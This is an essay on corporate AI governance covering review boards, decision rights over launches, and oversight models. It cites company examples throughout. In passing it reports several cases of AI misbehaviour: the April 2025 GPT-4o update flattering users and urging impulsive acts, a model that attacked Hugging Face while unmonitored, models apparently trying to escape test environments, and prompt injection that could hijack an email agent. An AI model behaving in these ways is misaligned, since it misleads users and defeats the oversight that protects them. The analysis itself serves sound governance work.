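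Reviewers should write down their opinions before they meet, because a junior ethicist may drop an objection after hearing a vice-president praise the product. The meeting can then concentrate on the points where the written opinions differ.

A condition such as "improve protection for younger users" is too vague to check. It is much easier to check a condition that requires the engineer to disable the two-day message for accounts under 18 by the end of week five, and the user researcher to confirm this with three test accounts. Conditions that fall due after release need a consequence, since by then the team will be busy with its next project. The company could, for example, switch the feature off if nobody has confirmed by the deadline that the condition has been met.

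Sign-off should apply to one version of the product. If the supplier updates the model or the team rewrites the chatbot's instructions, the team should answer the sorting questions again. The company also needs rules on who may overrule a refusal to sign off.

The first check after release compares the results with the prediction. If the chatbot team chose to detect goodbyes and answer with a fixed farewell, it predicted about 116 replies a day that press a child to stay. If it finds 400 such replies, the simulated teenagers did not behave like the real ones, and the reviewers should reopen the case.

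### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has a broad review for generative AI and a narrower one for what it calls sensitive uses. In the broad review, employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply to their product. Nearly 2,500 products and features went through the broad review between July 2025 and June 2026.

The Office of Responsible AI runs the narrower review. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The study app's chatbot would probably qualify because of the risk of psychological injury. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing with the OECD, adds that product teams must notify the office of sensitive uses. Microsoft also has a category of restricted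 uses, and says it does not allow its staff to deploy another firm's application for any of these.

The sensitive-uses team received more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, nearly a quarter of the just over 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30% involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, most often in healthcare.

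One of the agents was Copilot Cowork, which sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers. The sensitive-uses team worked with Microsoft's red team, which tries to make AI systems misbehave. A main concern was that instructions hidden in outside content, such as a web page, could take control of the agent. The product team tested for this and added safeguards. Cowork must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

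Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices, also went to sensitive-use review. The reviewers and product team worried that it would answer without asking for missing information, such as whether someone with calf pain had recently taken a long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft offered it to selected American adults.

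These accounts are more informative than a statement of principles, but they describe the safeguards and not the plan before the review, so they don't show what the review changed. The Cowork team, for example, might have intended to require the user's approval from the start. Microsoft also does not say how many cases its reviewers refused or sent back, or how long the reviews took. The figure of 2,500 releases is hard to interpret too, because Microsoft says in one passage that it "assessed" them and in another that employees submitted them "to receive guidance from experts". The total averages about 48 a week, and the software may have handled many of them with little human attention.

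Microsoft gives more detail about what happens after release. Its security response centre received over 11,000 reports of possible problems in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to read files without the access appearing in the audit log, which a customer would check after a break-in. Microsoft searched more than 90 million other log entries, found no evidence that anyone had harmed a customer this way, and fixed the fault. A review before release might easily have missed the fault, because the product appeared to work normally.

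### IBM's board and its contacts in each business unit

IBM relies more on people inside the business units. Each unit has AI ethics "focal points", who are trained to be the first contact for concerns about a project. Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, an article on IBM's website based on a case study by the research firm Gartner, describes the process. When someone identifies an ethical issue, the focal point assesses the project and deals with it if the risk is low. Higher-risk projects receive a formal assessment and go to a central board.

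IBM set up the board in 2019 as the AI Ethics Board and has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. A committee of senior executives oversees it, and a project office helps set its agenda and keeps it in touch with the focal points. In a report on the board's first five years, IBM (2024) says the assessment considers the data behind a system, who will use it and where, and whether it could have harmful secondary uses. The board and focal points then set safeguards for the planned use.

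To save time, focal points can also consult the board's earlier decisions and a list of uses that always need its approval. If the board approved a tool for summarising meetings last year on condition that everyone present knew about it, a focal point can apply the same condition to a similar tool this year. But the focal point might wrongly treat the new tool as the same case even if it also scores how much each employee contributed.

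The main weakness of IBM's system, as Reed describes it, is that an assessment begins only after somebody has identified an issue. IBM expects focal points to look for issues, but they work in the units whose projects they assess, so they face the same pressures as embedded specialists. Microsoft's questionnaire applies whether or not anyone is worried. However, a focal point who knows the unit may notice something that a short questionnaire leaves out.

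The two companies differ a good deal in what they publish:

| | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| First sorting | Software, using employees' answers | A focal point in the business unit |
| Reason for full review | Any of three criteria | The focal point's assessment, or a list of uses that need the board's approval |
| Cases reported | More than 450 sensitive uses in a year | No number |
| Refusals, delays and conditions | A few examples of safeguards, but no numbers | No examples or numbers |
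| What an outsider can check | Whether released products have the safeguards described | Who leads the board, and its published guidance |

IBM's *Data and Policies* reports 55 work-related injuries in 2025 and 36 tonnes of nitrogen oxide emissions, but not the number of AI projects the company's board reviewed. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* reports that requests to use outside data went through 58% faster. That is useful to developers, but it does not measure how well the board judges a product. The same page gives the number of data sets and models approved for possible reuse as more than 2,000 in one place and more than 1,000 in another.

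An outsider could test whether Cowork asks before sending an email, but can't tell from these documents whether either company has ever refused a profitable product. Both companies could publish the number of refusals without naming the products.

### What Hadley and colleagues learned about review boards

Companies seldom let researchers watch these boards at work. The most detailed study is Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort's *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). They interviewed 17 people in the summer of 2023, mostly technical staff, from companies, universities, governments and non-profits. Eight had a board or committee that reviewed algorithms: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

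The boards' methods and speed varied a lot. Both finance boards reviewed every model, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. In one health organisation, clinicians gave their views when developers asked. At one financial company, low-risk approvals could be almost instant, and complex ones took two weeks to a month. One health organisation needed more than a year for tools used with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. The study app's six-week schedule would fit the finance board's review times but not the health board's.

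Hadley and colleagues asked all 17 interviewees what successful governance required. Ten mentioned fitting it into bodies or methods the organisation already had. Six mentioned support from leaders, six said developers had to be receptive, and six pointed to an existing culture of regulation. One interviewee said, in effect, that employees care about governance if their boss does.

These counts reflect people's opinions about what helps. The researchers did not compare successful boards with unsuccessful ones, and would have found it hard to, because nearly everyone with a board struggled to say what success meant. Some boards counted reviews or registered tools. One finance board relied on the absence of public failures, which could be due to luck as easily as to good review. Nine of the 17 interviewees had no board. Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective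 approaches, but their evidence shows mainly that people who have boards use them and that many others would like one.

Five of the eight boards could stop an algorithm, but the technology board, the government board and one of the health boards could not. Hadley and colleagues suggest the difference may reflect each organisation's culture, and the interviews partly show how. Banks already had staff who checked financial models before use, so an AI review could rely on their authority and fit into the time already scheduled for their checks. A technology company without such staff has to persuade product teams to accept a new obstacle. Thirteen interviewees described a conflict between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development.

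Membership also affects a board's place in the workflow. Five boards relied on volunteers. One struggled to get contributions on time because its members had other main jobs, but two others had more volunteers than they needed. Another organisation had required every developer to present to the board, but found the meetings too hard to schedule and switched to written reviews.

Hospitals and universities already have ethics committees for research on people, and some writers have proposed using them for AI. None of the interviewees thought these committees were enough. The committees review only research, and they often exempt data projects. They are not designed to monitor a system after release.

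The study includes very few people from each sector, and its one technology board cannot represent the industry. The researchers also deliberately chose technical staff, who may not have known what happened to a board's advice after it reached the executives.

### How a queue forms

A board with full authority can still fail if it has more cases than it has time to review. In an invented example, the company that makes the study app has 720 releases a year and sends one in ten to full review. Each full review takes 40 hours of specialists' time, including reading, testing, discussion and checking the conditions. The other releases get a 15-minute check. The company has four specialists, and each can spend 800 hours a year on reviews, about half their working time.

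| | One release in ten | One release in five |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews a year | 72 | 144 |
| Hours on full reviews | 2,880 | 5,760 |
| Hours on short checks | 162 | 144 |
| Total hours | 3,042 | 5,904 |
| Specialists needed | 3.8 | 7.4 |

Four specialists can only just manage the first workload, and teams will still sometimes have to wait because releases tend to come in bunches, for example before the school year starts.

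The share of releases that need full review could double even if the company made no more releases. For example, a new law might lead it to send every feature for children to full review. The four specialists have 3,200 hours a year between them. Short checks would take 144 of those hours, leaving enough for 76 full reviews. If 144 cases needed full review, 68 would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and a team that joined the queue then would wait almost eleven months.

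No company would tolerate that for long. A company could hire four more specialists, send fewer cases to full review, or have reviewers clear every case by spending 21 hours on each instead of 40. The last response is the hardest to detect, because the company's records would show no queue and twice as many completed reviews. A company that reports the number of its reviews should therefore also report the hours spent on them.

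### Meta's plan to automate risk reviews

Companies can also automate the review. Allyn and Bond, who had obtained internal documents, reported for NPR in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*). Until recently, human reviewers had done almost all of these assessments, checking whether a new feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content.

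Under Meta's new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks the AI had identified and the requirements to meet before launch. According to TipRanks's summary of the NPR report, the documents listed AI safety and risks to young people among the areas Meta might automate. A former Meta executive warned that the change would create higher risks (TechRepublic, *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, 2025).

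Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It said it had invested billions of dollars in privacy and wanted to streamline decisions. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that products in the European Union would continue to go through a separate process. Meta also said that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". Even if so, a model that applies familiar policies well may not recognise a new kind of harm.

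Meta's reply is compatible with the NPR report if about 90% of its launches are low-risk. Many probably are, because large companies make many small changes. Automation also applies rules consistently and gives human reviewers more time for difficult cases. However, Meta's legal obligations limit how far it can automate. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires it to review its products for privacy risks (Ha, 2025, *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments*, citing the NPR report).

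Meta's plan, like Microsoft's system, starts with a questionnaire. Microsoft says its software selects the requirements a team must meet, and that it has added quality controls to check that the selection is suitable. Meta's software, as NPR described it, would also give the decision. Both systems depend heavily on answers from people who want to release the product. The study app's manager could truthfully describe the two-day message as a "reminder to continue studying", and software trained on ordinary reminders would probably approve it.

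Rechecking a small random sample of automated decisions can easily miss rare dangerous releases. Suppose the study app's company automates decisions on 648 of its 720 yearly releases, and six of the 648 are dangerous but look harmless on the questionnaire. If specialists recheck 32 at random, about one in twenty, there is a 74% chance that they will find none of the six. Suppose also that 60 of the 648 releases affect children, and that all six dangerous ones are among them. If the specialists choose their 32 from those 60, the chance of finding none falls below 1%. Concentrating checks where harm is most likely can therefore find more dangerous releases in the same time, though a few random checks are still useful for catching unexpected problems.

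### What several signatures guarantee

Human reviewers can also approve things they should have refused. Staff from several Meta departments approved chatbot rules that allowed romantic roleplay with children, as Reuters reported in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (14 August 2025). The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots, according to Dawn's reprint of the Reuters article, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*.

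The rules also allowed chatbots to make false statements about medicine and to help a user argue that black people are less intelligent than white people, according to Global News. They allowed chatbots to demean people because of a protected characteristic, but not to dehumanise them. But the document said that permitted answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

Meta defended itself by saying that its policies prohibit content that sexualises children. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations with children*, it described the document's "examples, notes, and annotations" as separate from those policies. This may explain the approvals, since a busy lawyer could have read a sound policy and skipped hundreds of examples. But it is a weak defence of the review, because people who train a chatbot need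 examples to learn what a policy means, and a reviewer who skips them has not examined what the chatbot will do.

A mistake in such a document also affects more products than a mistake in a single launch review. Anyone who later checked a chatbot against the standards would have found that romantic roleplay with a child complied. The rules that reviewers use to judge products therefore need more scrutiny than an ordinary product.

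In the Reuters report, Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. Reviewers with long experience of users' posts might, out of habit, apply the same more permissive standard to material the platform produces. If the lawyers, policy staff and engineers all share that habit, requiring one more of them to sign off won't help much.

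The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how much anyone read. Suppose five reviewers all sign a 200-page document, and each has an even chance of noticing a harmful passage if they read it. If all five independently read the whole document, the chance that they all miss the passage is about 3%. If they divide the document into five 40-page parts, only one of them reads the passage, and the chance that it is missed is 50%.

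Requiring several functions to sign off guarantees that named people have a chance to object, which makes it harder for a department to say later that nobody had asked it, but it doesn't guarantee that executives will follow an objection. In early 2026, a court in New Mexico made public internal Meta documents filed in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. The filing alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved access for minors to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The state says Meta "rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff", according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, staff had already noticed the danger and a more careful review would not have changed the outcome.

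A company can make each signature more informative by asking signers to record which version they read, which question they answered and what they left to someone else. The study app's lawyer might write that she checked the chatbot's rules against the laws of New York and California and left the example conversations to the ethicist. If the ethicist has written that he left them to the lawyer, the senior manager can see before signing that nobody has read them.

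## Deciding who can delay or stop a launch

A lawyer and an ethicist can each record exactly what they read and still disagree with the business manager about the release. Decision rights determine whose view prevails. A rule such as "the responsible AI team must approve" is too vague to settle this, because companies use "approve" for anything from a courtesy consultation to a veto.

### Five rights and one disagreement

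Suppose the study app's lawyer has cleared the two-day message. The ethicist still opposes it because it may make pupils feel guilty, and the business manager wants it for the return visits. The outcome depends on which rights the company has given to whom.

| Right | What the holder can do | How the disagreement ends |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Give an opinion before the decision | The manager reads the ethicist's opinion and releases the message in week 6 |
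| To set conditions | Require changes before release | The message goes out in week 6, reworded and switched off for pupils under 16 |
| To delay | Hold the release for a fixed time | The user researcher interviews 100 more pupils, and the manager decides in week 8 |
| To refuse | Stop the release unless someone senior overrules the refusal | The chatbot goes out in week 6 without the message |
| To overrule with written reasons | Release despite a refusal, and sign an explanation | A vice-president releases the message and records why she accepts the risk |

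The ethicist could hold any of the first four rights. The fifth belongs to someone senior to both sides.

Consultation at least leaves a record that the manager may have to explain later. New Mexico alleges that Meta's safety staff warned against giving minors access to its chatbots and that the chief executive went ahead. If this is true, the safety staff had only a consultative role in practice.

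A right to set conditions works well when the ethicist objects to the wording, but badly when she thinks the message should not exist. She may then set conditions that nobody could meet, which amounts to refusing without admitting it. A delay can also become a hidden refusal if she can renew it every two weeks. The company can prevent this by allowing one delay per release and requiring her to name the question she needs the extra time to answer.

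A company that gives its ethicist a right to refuse has to define what she can refuse. If she can only block the whole chatbot, she will hesitate to do so over one message, and the manager will accuse her of blocking the product to get her way. A right to refuse a single feature is easier to use.

The vice-president's written reasons should name the harm, the evidence for it, why she accepts the risk and what result would make her withdraw the message. For example, she might write that she will withdraw it if more than 2% of pupils in a follow-up survey say it makes them feel guilty. Writing down a specific commitment like this is much harder than telling a meeting that the concerns have been "taken on board".

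Escalation also needs deadlines. The ethicist and the product manager might get two working days to agree, the head of responsible AI and the head of product another three, and the vice-president five more. The total is ten working days, so a disagreement raised by the end of week 4 need not delay a release at the end of week 6. The message should stay off in the meantime, so that the product manager cannot settle the dispute by releasing it. The company must also decide what happens when a specialist does not reply. After five days without a reply, a harmless change can probably go ahead, but a feature that contacts children should wait.

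### What practitioners had and what they wanted

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. The interviewees worked in engineering, law, policy, product management and several other functions, and 21 were in the United States. The researchers sorted the answers into common practices, practices emerging in a few organisations, and hopes for the future.

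Formal decision rights were rare. Most interviewees described organisations that acted only when journalists or regulators pushed them. Several said people listened to their concerns because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but found it hard to get managers and the team to talk to each other, and said, "More senior people are making the decisions." Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it outside their official jobs, so many of them had no position that a company could have given decision rights.

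Interviewees at a few organisations mentioned firmer processes that had begun to develop, including routes for escalating problems to management, internal review boards, ways of holding teams to their commitments, and release rules that people consistently followed. When asked about an ideal future, most imagined that every new feature would need a responsible AI review and report before release. That requirement alone would not settle who decides whether to launch if the report is unfavourable.

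The proposal for a veto came from an exercise that Rakova and colleagues ran after their interviews. They presented early findings at a machine-learning conference and asked 13 groups of four to six people to improve a fictional company. Several groups said that the company must first ask whether an AI system was appropriate at all, and stop work if it was not. They wanted people at many levels to have a veto, including individual employees, internal committees, investors and board members. They considered it most important that nobody could overrule a decision to stop.

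The workshop participants had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI, and they did not have to run the fictional company afterwards. Their proposal would be very hard to operate as it stands. If ten people could each stop a release, and each independently objected to one release in twenty, they would stop about 40% of releases. But the groups were right to ask first whether to build the system, when dropping the idea would waste little work.

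### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update despite doubts from some of its own testers, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, combined several changes intended partly to make better use of user feedback and the chatbot's memory. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

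Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence. Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff then spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy at this stage, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

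OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but none of the tests required for a launch measured either.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". OpenAI writes "we decided" without naming a person or committee, and does not say how many testers had doubts or whether any of them could have asked for a delay. As far as outsiders can tell, the testers only had a right to be consulted.

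The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then changed its approval rules, saying it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour at each launch and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues as reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

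The trial with volunteers may be the most useful of these changes, because two days of ordinary use revealed the problem with the April update. OpenAI describes its choice then as one between launching the update and withholding it, but the right to delay the launch for a week and run such a trial might have been all the testers needed.

### Why the measured benefit won

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. That mistake is understandable. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that OpenAI's process produces something like hundreds of signals before a release, that odd models are common, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". A manager who delays a launch because a few colleagues have a bad feeling will have to defend the decision to people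 who can point to good test results.

The company also sees the benefit before the harm. A rise in return visits appears within days and counts towards somebody's targets, while a child's growing dependence may take months to show or never appear in the company's figures. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they had no measure that captured the value of their work. Some considered misleading measures a bigger threat than having none.

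The A/B test of GPT-4o was misleading because it measured whether people liked the model. People often like flattery, so a flattering model should do well on such a test. The good result therefore gave almost no reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

The study app's company could make the same mistake with its two-day message. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the message manipulates users through guilt. A test has a 90% chance of showing more return visits if the message is manipulative, and a 60% chance if it is only a helpful reminder. Out of 100 such messages, 30 would be manipulative, and 27 of those would pass the test. Of the 70 helpful reminders, 42 would pass. So 39% of the 69 messages that pass would be manipulative. A successful test should therefore make the company slightly more worried about guilt, but the manager will probably present it as a reason to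 stop worrying.

A rule to prevent this has to separate the two questions. When a named tester or specialist records a concern about harm, the release should wait for a short fixed period, and only evidence about that harm can answer the concern. The executive with the power to overrule the concern can cite revenue or user ratings as reasons for accepting the risk, but not as evidence that the risk is small. In the study app, more return visits would not answer the ethicist's concern about guilt, but interviews with pupils who had received the message might.

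The executive also needs a way to decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a two-week delay costs the company $50,000, two weeks of interviews would settle whether the message works through guilt, and the company would pay $500,000 to avoid manipulating its pupils. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of manipulation is above 10%. The $500,000 figure is a moral judgement expressed as a price, and people will argue about it. But with this method, the company can act on a doubt without first having to be certain.

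OpenAI's new rule is stricter than the one above because it commits the company to blocking a launch, not just delaying it. But OpenAI has not explained how strong a qualitative signal must be or who judges it. If the people who want the launch make that judgement, a tester who is only slightly uneasy may be overruled again.

### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

A right to refuse a launch is also useless if the product can go out without the knowledge of whoever holds that right. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's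 model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not approved the test beforehand.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting of several hours in which nobody had mentioned it.

It isn't publicly known whether the people who ran the test ignored the rule, had never heard of it or thought a small trial didn't count as a release. The last is quite plausible, since engineers at large companies constantly try new versions on a small share of users. A company should therefore define a release as the moment when anyone outside it can use the system, even if only 200 people in one country can.

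The rule would also be harder to break if the software enforced it. The study app's release system could block a feature for all real accounts until someone had approved that exact version. An engineer could still get around this, but only knowingly. Enforcement is harder when two companies share a model. Once OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy, the board had to rely on Microsoft to wait.

### Who decides at frontier developers

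Frontier developers publish frameworks for their most dangerous models, and these are more specific about decision rights than most companies' rules.

| Developer and version | Who prepares the case or advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts, who draft a report on the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from several functions | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints |
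| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The staff who write the argument that the model is safe | One or more internal councils |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve relevant decisions to develop or release a model. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

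The board and the trust must approve the report in advance only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. Requiring more approval in this case is sensible, because any developer in a race could use the argument to justify almost anything. The chief executive and the officer presumably judge first whether the argument plays a "major role", although the board and the trust receive the report either way and could disagree. The policy's governance rules do not cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, but using it requires standing up to the most powerful person in the company.

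Anthropic has also changed when it must pause development. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe. Otherwise, pausing is mostly at its discretion. A revision in April made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

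Anthropic used that freedom in November. It delayed the start of training on its next model from November to January, and will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in general releases, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also reports a delay to training.

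Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks developers need to slow down. The delay is good evidence that a chief executive will sometimes postpone a launch even when that means a real sacrifice. We can infer little from it about what would happen if the Responsible Scaling Officer wanted a six-week delay and the chief executive did not.

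Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a deputy decides. The board can reverse the decision. The safety specialists therefore have a right to be consulted, and can also advise the board if it asks. Since the reorganisation of July 2026, the head of the safety teams has also been responsible for research.

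OpenAI is now replacing this framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in August the company announced that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building, and paused about two weeks of training. It had also paused work on a model called Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing certain advanced training runs.

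This would move the decision from launch to training. That makes sense after the attack on Hugging Face, because unreleased models caused the damage, and someone who could only refuse a launch would have had no power to stop it.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave the decision to company bodies and named three as examples: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A group may be harder to pressure than one officer. But the framework did not specify which council would decide a particular case, so a product leader might have had some choice over which one did. Google has since revised the framework and reorganised the laboratory, and the councils may have changed too.

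All three frameworks concern catastrophic or very severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. A flattering chatbot or a message that makes children feel guilty would normally fall outside them. OpenAI already had its Safety Advisory Group when it released the GPT-4o update, but its account of that decision does not mention the group. A company that copies one of these frameworks still has to decide who can delay or stop a launch over less severe harms.

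### Stopping by default

Some newer rules pause or delay work without requiring anyone to object. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and that the work pauses automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic has a similar system that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment. Staff also don't have to argue for Anthropic's 14-day wait.

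With an automatic pause, someone has to justify resuming the launch, whereas under an ordinary right to delay, a junior employee must persuade busy people to stop it. The automatic pause helps most when a decision is urgent and the person who noticed the problem has little power.

However, an automatic pause cannot trigger if the company is not monitoring the model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing a training run needs, according to Constantin, so managers will always have a reason to exempt a run that looks safe. A company should therefore give the right to grant exemptions to someone who does not need the computing power.

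The study app could use a much simpler default. The release system could keep any feature that contacts children switched off until the user researcher enters a result.

### The case against a specialist veto

Product managers have reasonable objections to letting specialists refuse a launch. Reviews can cause delays, and specialists may refuse too often because they usually get the blame for a harmful product they approved, while nobody blames them for stopping a useful one. If they stop a good chatbot, the lonely teenagers it would have helped won't know they missed it, and some will use a worse one from another company. Anthropic makes a similar argument, on a larger scale, against pausing AI development on its own.

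How long a review delays a launch depends partly on how the company designs it. Both finance boards in the interviews by Hadley and colleagues could stop a model, yet one financial company cleared low-risk models almost instantly. A specialist cannot hold up a release for long if she must give reasons within five days and a vice-president can overrule her. The company should also record what happens to the features she blocks. If she blocks eight in a year and six later launch unchanged without trouble, she is probably too cautious.

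The argument about competitors is stronger, but it applies best to decisions about a whole class of technology. Removing one message from a study app is unlikely to send many teenagers to a rival, and if it did, the company would see this in its own figures.

A second objection is that a veto lets product managers shift blame to the specialists. If a specialist has the final word, the product manager can answer any complaint by saying that the responsible AI team approved the feature. The company can avoid this by letting specialists block a launch but not approve one. If the specialist does not object, the manager still signs the release and is accountable for the result.

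Critics also worry that product teams will stop thinking about harm and leave it to the reviewer. Requiring the team to write its own account of possible harms before a specialist sees the plan should help, because the specialist can send back an account that lacks detail. This is probably still the hardest objection to answer fully, because the study app's engineers make hundreds of small decisions that nobody will review, and a habit of leaving harm for others to consider would affect all of them.

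A veto may also make people secretive. A product manager can show an early idea to an ethicist who only gives advice, but if she can block it, he may wait until it has powerful supporters. But specialists without any power have to rely on goodwill, and interviews by Ali and colleagues suggest that this exhausts them and exposes them to retaliation. Nobody appears to have compared similar companies with and without a veto, so companies have to decide based on these arguments and on cases such as GPT-4o.

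They favour a limited veto. The study app's specialists should be able to delay any release once, for up to two weeks, and to refuse features on a short published list, such as those that contact children unprompted or respond to talk of self-harm. For everything else, the specialists would set conditions or give advice. A named vice-president could overrule a refusal in writing, but if her bonus depends on the release, someone with no stake in it should read her reasons before the feature goes out.

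## Setting up independent checks and ways to raise concerns

The specialist who refuses a feature, the vice-president who overrules her and the colleague who reads the vice-president's reasons all work for the same chief executive, so each has a reason to go along with a release he badly wants. A company can reduce this danger by letting some people bypass him, such as auditors who report to the board of directors, members of a separate body with power over the company, or ordinary employees with a safe way to report what they have seen.

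### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model. The first line makes the product and owns its risks. The second line gives the first expert advice, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, a team that checks how well the other two manage risk and reports directly to the board. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, suggested who would fill each line at an AI company. The study app's company could manage with fewer people:

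| Line | At a large AI company | At the study app's company | What the board might hear about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Product managers or research leads, and the executives above them | The chatbot's product manager | "It presses a child to stay in fewer than 1% of conversations" |
| Second | Risk management, legal and compliance staff | The four specialists and the lawyer | "The test used simulated teenagers, so the true rate may be higher" |
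| Third | Internal audit | An outside auditor hired by the board | "Nobody repeated the test after the supplier updated the model" |

Most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) presents internal audit as a remedy. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that report is. Auditors therefore have to stay out of the decisions they check, since someone who helped design the study app's goodbye test, for example, can't judge it fairly.

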